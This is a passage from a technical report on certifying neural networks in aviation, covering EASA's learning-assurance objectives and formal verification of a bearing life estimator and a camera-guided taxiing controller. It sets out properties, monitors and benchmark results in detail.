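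EASA's main example is Daedalean's system, which uses a camera on the aircraft's nose to find the runway and guide the pilot towards it. Its OD has six main parameters: altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds the brightness and contrast of the camera image. Each ODD parameter needs a range and a distribution, and one range may depend on another, as when the permitted altitude depends on the distance to the runway.

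The ODD may be narrower than the OD, for instance if the network performs poorly in haze that the aircraft is allowed to fly in. The rest of the system then has to work without the network in those conditions. In exceptional cases, a range in the ODD may be wider than in the OD, because training on more extreme conditions can improve performance.

A verifier also has to translate the ODD into a region of network inputs, and EASA gives no general method for doing this. In the runway example, the input space is the set of 512-by-512 colour images that a specific camera can capture over a given part of the world under specified conditions. Each image has 786,432 values, and no formula defines which images belong to the set.

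Individual conditions are sometimes easier. Suppose the camera is level and covers 60 degrees, the aircraft is 1,000 metres from a runway that is 1,500 metres long, and the surroundings are flat. A point on the runway then appears below the horizon by this number of pixel rows:

rows = 443 × (camera's height above the point) / (distance to the point)

Camera height and runway slope both move the edges of the runway in the image. Visibility changes its contrast. One common definition puts the visibility *V* at the distance over which haze reduces contrast to 5%, so in uniform haze a point at distance *d* keeps a share *t* = 0.05<sup>*d*/*V*</sup> of its contrast, and its pixel has the value:

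hazy value = *t* × clear value + (1 − *t*) × brightness of the haze

| Condition | Range | Effect on the image | Input bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 45 to 60 m | Near edge lies 20 to 27 rows below the horizon | Yes, with a model of the runway |
| Runway slope, seen from 50 m | 1% down to 1% up | Far edge lies 12 to 6 rows below the horizon | Yes, with a model of the runway |
| Visibility in uniform haze | 5 km or more | At least 55% of contrast remains at the near edge and 22% at the far edge | Yes, if the brightness of the haze is known |
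| Patchy fog, low sun, rain on the lens | "Good visibility" | No reliable formula | No |

Even the bounds in the first three rows are not simple. As the camera height varies, a pixel near the runway's edge can show either asphalt or grass, so its range has to include both. As in the MetaRoom benchmark, the resulting region contains images that the camera could never record. The bounds also apply to only one runway, and another airport would need another model. A network that received the height as a number from an altimeter would need only the condition 45 ≤ *h* ≤ 60.

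EASA accepts that some conditions need "a semantic approach", meaning a description in words, especially in computer vision. Subject experts should review these descriptions along with the numerical ranges. It would be useful to give the assessor a list of every parameter in the operational design domain (ODD), stating whether the developer turned it into input bounds or only tested it. Without that list, a reader could easily mistake a proof that covers only camera height for one that covers the whole ODD.

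### Monitoring the domain

Objective EXP-05 calls for a system that can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. This matters because a proof covers only the inputs in a stated region *D*. If the monitor accepts only inputs in *D*, the proof covers every input the system relies on.

When the inputs are numbers, a monitor can check exactly whether they fall within the range a proof covers by comparing each one with its limits. If the proof covers images from a range of camera heights, the monitor also has to allow for error in measuring the height. For example, if the proof covers true heights from 45 to 60 metres and the altimeter may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the monitor should accept only readings from 47 to 58 metres.

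For images in general, the monitor is usually a statistical detector that scores how much an image resembles the training data. The developers of the runway system used one, based on a method called ODIN, to help check the completeness of their data. Such a detector sometimes rejects an image inside *D*, which makes the system less available but leaves the proof intact. It also sometimes accepts an image outside *D*, which is worse because the system then relies on an output that the proof does not cover.

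Suppose one image in 1,000 lies outside *D* and the detector catches 95% of these. The detector then misses one image in 20,000. At ten images per second, that is one miss every 33 minutes on average, although the misses would probably cluster when a cloud or a patch of glare appears. The proof remains valid, but the claim about the monitored system is now partly statistical.

EASA also defines a harder case, the novelty, which is an input that falls within every range in the ODD but would fall outside a properly described ODD. For example, wildfire smoke could turn the light orange while brightness and contrast stay within their limits. A monitor that checks only those two would accept the image, even though the region that the verifier examined did not include orange light.

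The system must also respond safely when it rejects an input. The runway system has separate functions for deciding whether to enable its output and for signalling the pilot to abort the landing. A proof that the network is robust does not show that these functions act in time.

### Stability and robustness in the objectives

EASA uses "stability" to describe both the training process and the finished network. A learning algorithm is stable if the model it produces "does not change a lot under perturbations of the training data set". Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of this kind of stability. Possible causes of instability include wrong labels, replaced examples and the random numbers used to start training. The developers of the runway system trained it repeatedly on different subsets of the data and compared the results.

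A proof about one trained network is not evidence of this kind of stability, because a second training run might produce a network that fails the same property. A developer could verify several trained copies, but the authority approves only one, so the stability of that network matters more for most safety arguments.

EASA defines the stability of a trained model by a formula:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε, where *x* and *x*′ are in *X*

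Here δ limits the change in the input and ε limits the change in the output, the reverse of their use in earlier sections. The property covers any two nearby inputs *x* and *x*′ in *X*, so it is global if *X* is the whole input domain. A Lipschitz bound *L* proves it whenever *L*δ ≤ ε. The formula suits networks that return quantities, such as the positions of a runway's corners, but for class labels it would fail wherever two classes meet.

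The definition does not set values for δ or ε. If a network's output always lies between 0 and 1, the formula holds for any ε above 1, however erratic the network is. Under Objective LM-02, the applicant therefore chooses acceptable levels in advance, with perturbations that are "representative of the ODD". A radius of 8/255 taken from research papers would not meet that description without evidence about the camera.

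Under Objective LM-12, the applicant should verify the model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The applicant has to consider perturbations expected in normal operation, such as sensor noise, in ordinary conditions as well as in edge cases (rare values of one parameter) and corner cases (rare combinations of several).

Objective LM-13 concerns "robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". Its test cases include snow and fog, inputs from outside the training distribution, and adversarial inputs. EASA defines robustness as maintaining performance "under all foreseeable conditions", so outputs must be accurate as well as stable. A network that places the runway 50 metres too far left in every foggy image would not meet this definition, even though its error is consistent.

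LM-12 and LM-13 overlap because edge and corner cases appear under both. They differ more clearly in what the developer measures, which is how far the output moves for LM-12 and how well the network performs for LM-13.

Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat both checks for the inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The list of test cases under IMP-10 leaves out adversarial inputs. This omission seems to be a mistake, since Jia and Rinard showed that some adversarial inputs work only on a particular implementation.

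### The place of formal methods

EASA names formal methods as a possible means of compliance with LM-13. It calls them "promising" but notes that, on current research, they appear "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests using optimisation tools to search for adversarial inputs, adding these to the data and retraining. This uses a verifier to find faults rather than to prove there are none. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the developer has to repeat any earlier proofs.

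LM-12 concerns the property that a verifier can check most directly, but it does not mention formal methods, probably because local proofs around sample images do not cover a whole ODD.

EASA expects more of formal methods under Objective IMP-06, which is for the applicant to verify that converting the trained model has not damaged its properties. In the stated means of compliance, EASA expects specific verification methods, "e.g. formal methods", to be necessary. The accompanying text is less strict, and in it EASA also allows the applicant to run the same test data on the original and converted models and compare the results.

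A proof can carry over from the trained model *f* to the inference model *g* if their outputs never differ by more than some τ. If a small input change moves the output of *f* by less than ε, then:

‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ ‖*g*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*′)‖ + ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ + ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ < ε + 2τ

If a runway corner moves by less than 4 pixels in the trained model and the conversion error is at most 0.5 pixels, the limit becomes 5 pixels. Test images alone cannot establish τ, just as they cannot establish the margin for rounding. In a joint study of a maintenance estimator, EASA and Collins Aerospace had already tried formal methods on a regression network.

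Even a complete set of proofs would meet only some of the objectives. The applicant also has to measure performance on independent test data, test the network against its requirements, and assess how failures would affect the aircraft. In the runway example, the requirements are conditions on the distribution of errors over sequences of images, so a worst-case proof about single images does not directly show that the network meets them.

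Under Objective LM-16, the evaluation of performance should cover at least all pairs of ODD parameters. The runway example lists eight parameters, which make 28 pairs. If the developer divides each parameter into five ranges, there are 700 pairs of ranges but 390,625 combinations of all eight parameters. Testing every pair of ranges is feasible because each image covers 28 of them, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach. The evaluation of stability should cover the whole ODD.

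### The same words in ISO/IEC 24029-2

EASA follows the work of SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 24029-2, but the two documents use several of the same words differently.

| Term | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | EASA, Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment | OD for the system and ODD for the part with the network; the ODD includes distributions and dependencies |
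| Criterion | Rule for judging whether a property holds | Closest equivalent: metrics with acceptable levels, which the applicant chooses |
| Stability | Extent to which the output stays the same when inputs change over a domain | Separate definitions for the learning algorithm and the trained model |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when inputs vary | In the runway example, the effect of the network's errors on the estimated position of the aircraft |
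| Relevance | Order in which inputs matter to an output | For data, suitability for the intended use; questions about influential inputs belong to explainability |
| Reachability | Whether an agent can enter given states | No equivalent among the objectives for the trained model; behaviour over time is a matter for the wider system |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance under varying conditions | Maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions |

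The difference in the meaning of "stability" is the most likely to mislead. An ISO/IEC stability criterion may require the same label throughout a domain, whereas EASA's formula limits how much the output can change between nearby inputs but allows it to vary across the domain. A network that estimates distance to the runway should satisfy EASA's formula while giving very different outputs at 500 and 3,000 metres.

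ISO/IEC and EASA also use "reliability" differently. The quality model cited in the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, while EASA defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its function for a specified time without failure. A stability proof can therefore support a claim of reliability in the ISO/IEC sense without establishing the probability in EASA's definition.

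### Whether applicants can meet the objectives

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems, because a system's behaviour depends on the data it receives in operation and fine-tuning a network makes earlier proofs obsolete. They write about cars, but these reasons would apply equally to aircraft. They favour data-based assurance, in which developers test their assumptions, monitor them in operation, and narrow the system's scope or change the method when the assumptions fail.

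Their point about operational data is weaker than it looks, because a frozen network is a fixed function of its input, even if its internal calculations adapt to each image, and verifiers already handle small vision transformers. The point about fine-tuning is correct, but a developer can run the verifier again afterwards. A more serious difficulty is that assumptions about the domain are often implicit in the training and test data, as Ullrich and colleagues observe, and a verifier cannot check assumptions that are not written down.

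If "covering the whole ODD" in LM-12 means a proof for every possible image, no current tool can deliver it for a camera network. The means of compliance requires only verification cases, which a developer can supply by testing across the ODD. That reading makes the objective achievable, but the result is a well-spread set of tests rather than a proof. EASA's runway example includes no stability proof. Under LM-12 and LM-13, it refers to maps of the influential pixels and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the position estimate. EASA does not claim that its examples meet every objective.

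EASA openly acknowledges a similar gap for Objective LM-04, which asks for a guaranteed limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. One formula in the concept paper is:

gap < √((*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*q*)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the type of network, and *q* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If *d* is one million and *q* is 5%, ten million images give a limit of 55 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With a billion images, the limit is still 8.7 points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks and refers instead to limits based on a separate test set. By a standard inequality, 10,000 independent test images limit the gap between the measured and true error rates to about 1.2 points with 95% confidence, whatever the network's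 complexity.

More broadly, EASA allows for objectives that an applicant cannot fully meet. The applicant should first minimise the remaining risk and then mitigate it through other parts of the system. EASA also scales the objectives to the consequences of failure. This approach is reasonable provided that the applicant states which parts of the ODD have no proof, since otherwise nobody can tell what the mitigation has to cover.

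SAE International and EUROCAE respond by limiting where applicants may use the standard. Aviation engineers grade equipment from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The 2025 draft covers only networks trained offline on labelled data and goes no higher than level C. EASA's runway system can contribute to "hazardous" failures, which normally require level B. The first issue of the standard will not cover it unless its designers can justify a lower level for the network, for example through an independent backup.

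## A maintenance estimator: formal properties for a regression network

In 2022 Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, gave the verification competition three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The company and EASA also studied such an estimator for bearings, and published the results in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Like ACAS Xu, the estimator receives measurements, but hundreds of them, so its domain is closer in size to a small image classifier's.

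In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), Darren Cofer of Collins explains the interest in proofs. Developers of conventional aviation software must show that their tests exercise all the code. A network runs almost the same code for every input, so a few tests reach full coverage and can still miss unintended behaviour.

### The task and the networks

Remaining useful life is the time a component can keep working before it needs repair or replacement. With a good estimate, mechanics can replace a bearing when it is worn instead of on a fixed date. EASA's summary of ForMuLA describes an estimator for maintenance on the ground, though Ladner and colleagues note that such estimates could also inform pilots in flight.

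The input is a time window of readings from several sensors at successive moments. Twenty quantities at twenty moments, for example, make 400 inputs. The three networks have between 400 and 800 inputs and between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. They are convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the input, so they can recognise a pattern, such as a sudden rise, wherever it occurs. Collins trained all three on the same records of components degrading in flight.

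### Why a quantity needs a tolerance

Unlike a classifier's label, which can stay the same while its scores change, an estimate in hours almost always changes slightly when a reading does. Nearly every useful estimator would therefore fail a property that required a constant output, so the developer has to state how much change is acceptable.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives the property a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* around each sample. For a network with one output, the formula is:

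*g*(*z*) = max(*f*(*z*) − *u*, *l* − *f*(*z*)) ≤ 0 for every *z* in the region

*g* is positive when the output is outside the permitted range. Suppose the estimate at the sample is 120 hours, the permitted range is 90 to 125, and the outputs in the region run from 100 to 123. The largest value of *g* is then −2, so the property holds with two hours to spare.

The range in this example is deliberately asymmetric because overestimating a bearing's remaining life can leave a worn bearing in the aircraft, while underestimating it wastes a good one. A single tolerance for all samples may also be unsuitable, because an error of 20 hours matters little when a bearing has 1,000 hours left but a great deal when it has 30.

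### Robustness to a few changed readings

The engineering requirement is that a few inaccurate readings should not change the estimate much. Take the same sample and let four vibration readings of 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.4 each vary by up to 10%, while the other 396 inputs stay fixed. With a tolerance of 10 hours, the property is:

if 1.80 ≤ *z*₁ ≤ 2.20, 1.98 ≤ *z*₂ ≤ 2.42, 1.89 ≤ *z*₃ ≤ 2.31 and 2.16 ≤ *z*₄ ≤ 2.64, then 110 ≤ *f*(*z*) ≤ 130

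These numbers are illustrative. In the benchmark, the change is between 5% and 40% and affects 2 to 16 inputs, around points that a script picks at random from the test data. The same ranges appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

Ducoffe's example sets the allowance at 5% of the input's own value. This works badly if the developer has rescaled the readings so that their average is zero, because an average reading then gets no allowance. Taking 5% of the sensor's full range would give every reading the same allowance. The competition's description of the benchmark does not specify the base for the percentage, so an assessor would have to look at the query files.

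The number of changed inputs matters as much as the percentage. There are about 10<sup>28</sup> ways to choose 16 inputs out of 400, and a proof for one choice does not cover the others. Sixteen may also be too few for a realistic fault. If the window contains twenty readings from each sensor, one badly calibrated sensor changes twenty inputs. Letting all 400 vary would cover every choice at once, but the property would be harder to prove.

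At the top of the range, the property may be wrong. A vibration reading 40% higher could come from a faulty sensor or from a bearing that is wearing out, and in the second case the estimate ought to fall. Tramèr and colleagues showed the same problem for images, using altered digits.

### Monotonicity

For the estimator, monotonicity means that a worse reading must not lengthen the predicted life. If higher vibration is worse and the shift is up to 20%, the property at the same sample is:

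if 2.0 ≤ *z*₁ ≤ 2.40, 2.2 ≤ *z*₂ ≤ 2.64, 2.1 ≤ *z*₃ ≤ 2.52 and 2.4 ≤ *z*₄ ≤ 2.88, then *f*(*z*) ≤ 120

The limit of 120 hours is the network's own estimate at the sample, so nobody has to choose it. However, this puts the sample exactly on the boundary of the property. If a query describes failure as *f*(*z*) ≥ 120, the sample itself meets the condition, so the query is satisfiable for every network. The developer has to use a strict inequality or add a small margin, such as 0.01 hours.

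The formula compares each point only with the sample, so it allows the estimate to rise again farther from the sample. Suppose the network predicts 120 hours at the sample, 80 hours when all four readings are 10% worse, and 110 hours when they are 20% worse. The property holds, even though the predicted life rises by 30 hours as wear increases from the second point to the third. Ruling this out requires comparing every pair of points in the box, which takes two copies of the network in one query. Benchmark queries that work in VNN-LIB 1.0 can use only one copy, so they presumably compare points only with the sample.

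The developer also needs to know which direction, if any, is worse for each input. High temperature and low oil pressure may each be a bad sign, while the flight phase has no worse direction. Ducoffe accordingly lists only "partial" monotonicity (monotonicity in some of the inputs) as a requirement for surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for a slower calculation.

In one case, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) applies "monotonicity" to the sequence of values that an indicator takes within a window, not to the estimate's response to that indicator. The distinction affects which inputs are realistic. Wear usually raises a whole series of readings, but the box above also contains a series in which one reading jumps by 20% and its neighbours stay the same. A network may reasonably treat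 such a spike as noise.

### If-then ranges

An if-then property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For example:

if every vibration reading is between 6 and 8 mm/s and every temperature reading is between 90 and 110 °C, then 0 ≤ *f*(*z*) ≤ 60 hours

This property resembles the ACAS Xu properties and is not centred on a sample. An engineer can judge it from experience with worn bearings. The benchmark includes several if-then properties, which become harder to check as their input ranges widen.

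If-then properties are also the only type of the three that constrains the estimate itself. A network that outputs 50 hours for every input is perfectly robust and never lengthens the predicted life, so it passes the other two types at every point. It also passes the if-then example above, but it would fail a second if-then property that requires at least 500 hours for a bearing with low readings.

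The box is again weak because it ignores the order of the readings. It contains a series that alternates between 6 and 8 mm/s at every step, which a real bearing may never produce. A developer could limit the difference between neighbouring readings. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this limit, but a verifier built for boxes may not accept it.

Ladner and colleagues give the benchmark's ranges without an engineering reason for them. The table suggests where a product developer could find one.

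| Number | In the benchmark | Possible source for a product |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a reading | 5% to 40% | Sensor accuracy and calibration records |
| Readings changed at once | 2 to 16 | Analysis of how many readings one fault can affect |
| Tolerance on the estimate | Not given in the competition's description | Time between inspections |
| Worsening of a reading | 5% to 20% | Growth in the reading as parts wear |
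| If-then ranges | Several widths | Records of parts that ran until they failed |

### The three types under ISO/IEC 24029-2

The robustness property fits both stability and sensitivity. Since the output is a quantity, a developer would probably classify it as a sensitivity property, with the tolerance as the threshold. Kirov and colleagues call their version stability. Cofer also uses "stability" for the response to small changes around data points, and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. An assessor who reads "robustness verified" in a report about this estimator therefore has to find out whether it refers to small changes around data points or to inputs near that boundary.

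If-then properties fit stability reasonably well, because stability requires the output to stay within fixed limits over a stated domain. Temperature and vibration also work as attributes of a domain in ISO/IEC's sense.

Monotonicity does not clearly fit any of the four properties. Stability and sensitivity limit the size of a change regardless of direction. If the estimate must never increase when a reading rises, an estimator that drops from 500 hours to 10 when one reading rises by 5% can meet this requirement despite being very sensitive. One that gains half an hour violates it, even though the change is within any sensible stability tolerance. Relevance ranks inputs by their impact, also regardless of direction, and reachability needs a network that acts on its environment. A developer can still include monotonicity, but the standard offers no criterion for it. Giving the property its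 own name would be clearer than calling it a kind of sensitivity.

### What ForMuLA concluded

According to EASA's summary, formal methods can be used to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of key certification objectives. The demonstration on the bearing estimator combined them with statistical techniques, which were also used to check data quality. In the summary, EASA names scalability as the main challenge and recommends no particular tools. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite ForMuLA as a concrete example of using formal methods as a means of compliance.

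The claim here is only that formal methods can supply evidence, which is much weaker than saying that the proofs are sufficient. The gap is visible in Kirov and colleagues' work, where the requirements are global but are checked only at points of the test data, which they treat as representative. They leave to future work the evidence that this reduction is feasible and any mathematical bound on the error it introduces.

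Their method first bounds the output by abstract interpretation. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it runs a simulation to search for a counterexample. In the robustness example, the lower limit is 110 hours, so bounds of 105 to 128 would be too loose. If the lowest output the simulation then finds is 111, the property remains undecided, because the true minimum could be anywhere from 105 to 111.

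### Results on the benchmark in 2026

Scalability is no longer the obstacle for these networks. The 2026 competition used 62 instances, and seven tools solved all of them, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Vibecheck took less than 1.2 seconds on every instance. CORA proved the same 45 properties, most in about 0.4 seconds, but found none of the counterexamples. The sampling tool SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one property as holding, after 994 seconds.

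The 17 failures are hard to interpret because the published results list instances by number and do not separate the three types. A robustness failure at 40% might reflect a correct response to a worn bearing, whereas a monotonicity failure at 5% would be a reason to retrain the network. The result of 45 out of 62 is also not an estimate of how often the networks behave well, because it combines different networks, properties and sizes of change.

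Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, provide the trained networks, the test data and the procedures that generate the properties. With these, a developer who checked three properties at each of 10,000 test points would need a little over eight hours at one second per query, so there is no longer much reason to verify only a small random selection.

### What a local monotonicity proof adds

A monotonicity proof for one recorded window shows that the network would not have predicted a longer life if the chosen readings had been worse by any amount up to the stated shift and everything else had been the same. This rules out a dangerous error that testing a few worse readings could easily miss, since the estimate might have only a narrow bump.

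The monotonicity proof does not protect against a sensor that under-reports wear. Suppose the network predicts 120 hours, but the true vibration is 10% higher than the reading. Monotonicity guarantees that the network would predict at most 120 hours for the true vibration, but that prediction could be 20. A robustness proof with a lower limit of 110 would rule that out, so the two properties are more useful together. Neither shows that 120 hours is correct, because both use the network's own estimate as the reference.

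Extending the result to new windows requires sampling, under the same conditions as for certified accuracy. If a developer proves the property at all 1,000 of a set of independent, randomly chosen windows, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that it holds for at least 99.7% of windows in that population. If the windows come from only 20 bearings and all those from one bearing pass or fail together, the lower bound drops to 86%.

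Designers can avoid sampling by building monotonicity into the network. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* describes an estimator of remaining life whose predictions are guaranteed to decrease monotonically. One way to guarantee this is to add a steep enough linear term to a network with a known Lipschitz bound. If *h* can change by at most 2 for each unit of *x*, then *h*(*x*) − 2*x* never increases as *x* increases. The guarantee covers every input, but the restriction may reduce accuracy, and the designer still has to choose the right direction for each reading.

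In a talk that MathWorks hosts, Collins also proposed covering a whole domain by dividing the input space into regions and proving in each one that the network's error stays below a threshold. The method is meant for networks with few inputs. Five inputs with ten intervals each make 100,000 regions, but splitting each of the estimator's 400 inputs in two makes 2<sup>400</sup> regions, a number with 121 digits. For the most critical functions, Cofer would likewise start with networks that have a small number of sensor inputs with known limits.

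## Camera-guided taxiing: from the isolated network to the whole pipeline

A camera has thousands of inputs and no known limits on which images it can deliver. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a simulated Cessna that steers itself down a runway using a camera on its right wing. The network is only one stage in a loop:

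| Stage | In the taxiing example | Covered by a pixel-ball property? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A runway 20 metres wide with a dashed centre line | No |
| Lens and sensor | The wing camera | No |
| Image processing | Crops the image, turns it grey, shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifts the average brightness to 0.5 | No |
| Network | Estimates the distance *p* from the centre line and the heading error θ | **Yes** |
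| Filter | None; a product might smooth the estimates over several images | No |
| Controller | Turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ | No |
| Aircraft | Moves at 5 metres per second, which changes the next image | No |

A pixel-ball property guarantees very little about how this loop behaves. A network that always estimates *p* = 0 and θ = 0 is perfectly stable around every image, but the controller would then never steer, and an aircraft pointing 2 degrees off course would leave the runway in about a minute.

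The ball also contains images that could never reach the network. Image processing before the network gives every image an average brightness of 0.5, while nearly all the images in a ball have some other average. A proof for the ball is still valid, but a counterexample may be one of these unreachable images.

### Why nobody can write down the set of images

To prove a property of the whole loop, a verifier needs the set of images the camera could produce from each position. As with the landing camera in EASA's example, no formula defines that set. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that an image of a car 5 metres ahead also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. For the taxiing aircraft, the image depends on the light, skid marks and whether a dash of the centre line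 is in view.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network, a generator that draws an image for a requested state. They trained it as a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which another network, the discriminator, tries to tell drawn images from real ones, and both networks improve by competing.

The generator takes four numbers. Two describe the aircraft's state, *p* and θ, and the other two are latent variables, which have no assigned meaning and account for differences between images taken from the same state. The team's best generator was too complex for most verifiers, so they trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

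They then connected the generator's output to the input of the taxiing network. The combined network goes from four numbers to the estimates, so a verifier no longer has to reason about a region in 128 dimensions. The rest of the loop consists of three formulas, where hats mark the network's estimates:

φ = −0.74*p̂* − 0.44θ̂

next *p* = *p* + 5 · 0.05 · sin θ

next θ = θ + (5/5) · 0.05 · tan φ

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, its front and rear wheels are 5 metres apart, and each time step lasts 0.05 seconds. Angles in the steering formula must be in degrees. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists the heading error in radians, but an aircraft 10 metres off centre would then get a steering command of 7.4 radians, more than a full turn.

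The team could then follow the cell-by-cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer used for collision avoidance. The team divided the states, with *p* from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any combination of a state in the cell and latent values could produce. Because the latent variables may take new values at every step, the analysis includes image sequences that no real taxi run would contain. These extra sequences make the proof harder but do not invalidate it.

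### What the team proved

The aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, probably because it has too little time to turn.

The team also proved that if the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

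An aircraft can return to the centre and still leave the runway on the way. If it starts exactly at the edge and points 10 degrees outwards, it crosses the edge immediately, whatever the network does. Even with perfect estimates, it would go about 0.4 metres past the edge before turning back. The benchmark by Akinwande and colleagues requires the aircraft to stay on the runway from every one of these starting states, including this one, so no controller can satisfy it.

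Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with tighter bounds. They kept track of how the steering angle depends on the aircraft's state within a cell and analysed two control periods at once, which reduced the final region near the centre from 661 cells to 240. When they reran the original method, it took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle instead of 16. They don't explain the difference, so an assessor should not rely on the exact time.

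### The condition on the proof

Both results hold only for the images the generator can make, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. The generator learned from 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway, all from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The proof that the aircraft stays near the centre has no time limit, but at 5 metres per second the aircraft crosses that stretch in 40 seconds, and the camera then sees a part of the runway that was not in the training images. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

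The choice of latent values also changes what the proof covers. During training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1. The generator often produced flawed images near the ends of this range, so the team verified only values from −0.8 to 0.8, or 64% of the original square. This is sensible if the excluded region contains only flawed images, but someone has to check that it does.

A poor generator can make a proof nearly worthless. One of the team's simplified generators drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. A proof using it would not cover images with a dash in view, and the verifier would not warn of this.

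A generator's mistakes can also cause false alarms. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that joins a generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator draws a car at a requested distance, and the property requires the estimate to be close to that distance. If a verifier finds a counterexample, the estimator may have misread the image, or the generator may have drawn the car in the wrong place.

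### Measuring the gap to real images

Katz and colleagues measured the gap with a verifier. For each training image, they searched for the closest image the generator could produce from the same state. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changes from white to black or that all 128 pixels change by about 23 brightness steps. The test can expose types of image the generator cannot produce, but it used the same images that trained the generator.

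Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on images held back from training, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The generator in the taxiing proof averaged 0.849, and their own best model, about the same size, averaged 0.904. But the safety proof concerns the worst image, so a generator could have a high average and still fail to reproduce the one kind of glare that confuses the network. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a camera and that all their images come from simulators.

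A generated image can also closely match the original's pixels and still make the controller act differently. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared the controller's behaviour on generated and original images. One of their tests was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Their model's pixel error was about a twentieth of a cGAN's, yet the car's path was off by 3.05% of its range, compared with 3.52% for the cGAN. When they also trained the model to generate images that led to the same control actions as the originals, the deviation fell to 0.07%.

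This training makes the model that stands in for the camera depend on the controller under test, which is a drawback for an assessor. Geng, Li and colleagues found that if the training puts too much weight on matching actions, the model fits the controller instead of the camera. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by never adjusting their model to the controller.

The two teams also disagree about latent variables. Geng, Li and colleagues remove them because the variables' ranges have no physical meaning and inflate the set of images. Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state has no variation to verify. They use latent variables that represent physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a range of latent values corresponds to a range of physical conditions. Theirs is the better argument for an outdoor camera, since the light changes while the aircraft stands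 still, although removing the variables loses nothing in a simulated game whose picture depends only on the state.

### What verifiers can now handle

Better algorithms have made it possible to verify larger systems. Cai and colleagues introduced a benchmark in which a car must use greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels to brake for a stationary vehicle. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 safe, found collisions in 3,463, and left 3,868 undecided. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They also resolved more than 80% of the cells in a colour version that used their own image model.

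The number of unsafe cells makes the network look worse than it is. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this calculation, no controller could avoid a collision in about 32% of the state space. This region accounts for most of the 3,464 unsafe cells.

The number of proofs can also mislead when a change makes a controller easier to verify but slightly less safe. When Cai and colleagues slowed their controller from 20 decisions per second to 5, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the analysis had fewer steps in which to lose precision. But the number of cells with collisions rose by 4.4%.

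### Contracts for perception

Another approach, the perception contract, avoids modelling images. The contract states how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, and engineers then prove the system is safe whenever the error stays within that limit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes contracts this way. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier researchers built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing.

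A contract for the taxiing network might allow errors of 1 metre in *p* and 2 degrees in θ. The steering angle is then wrong by at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees. If both errors are constant and push the steering in the same direction, the aircraft settles 1.62 / 0.74, or about 2.2 metres, from the centre line. This is well inside the runway. A full proof must also cover errors that change from one image to the next.

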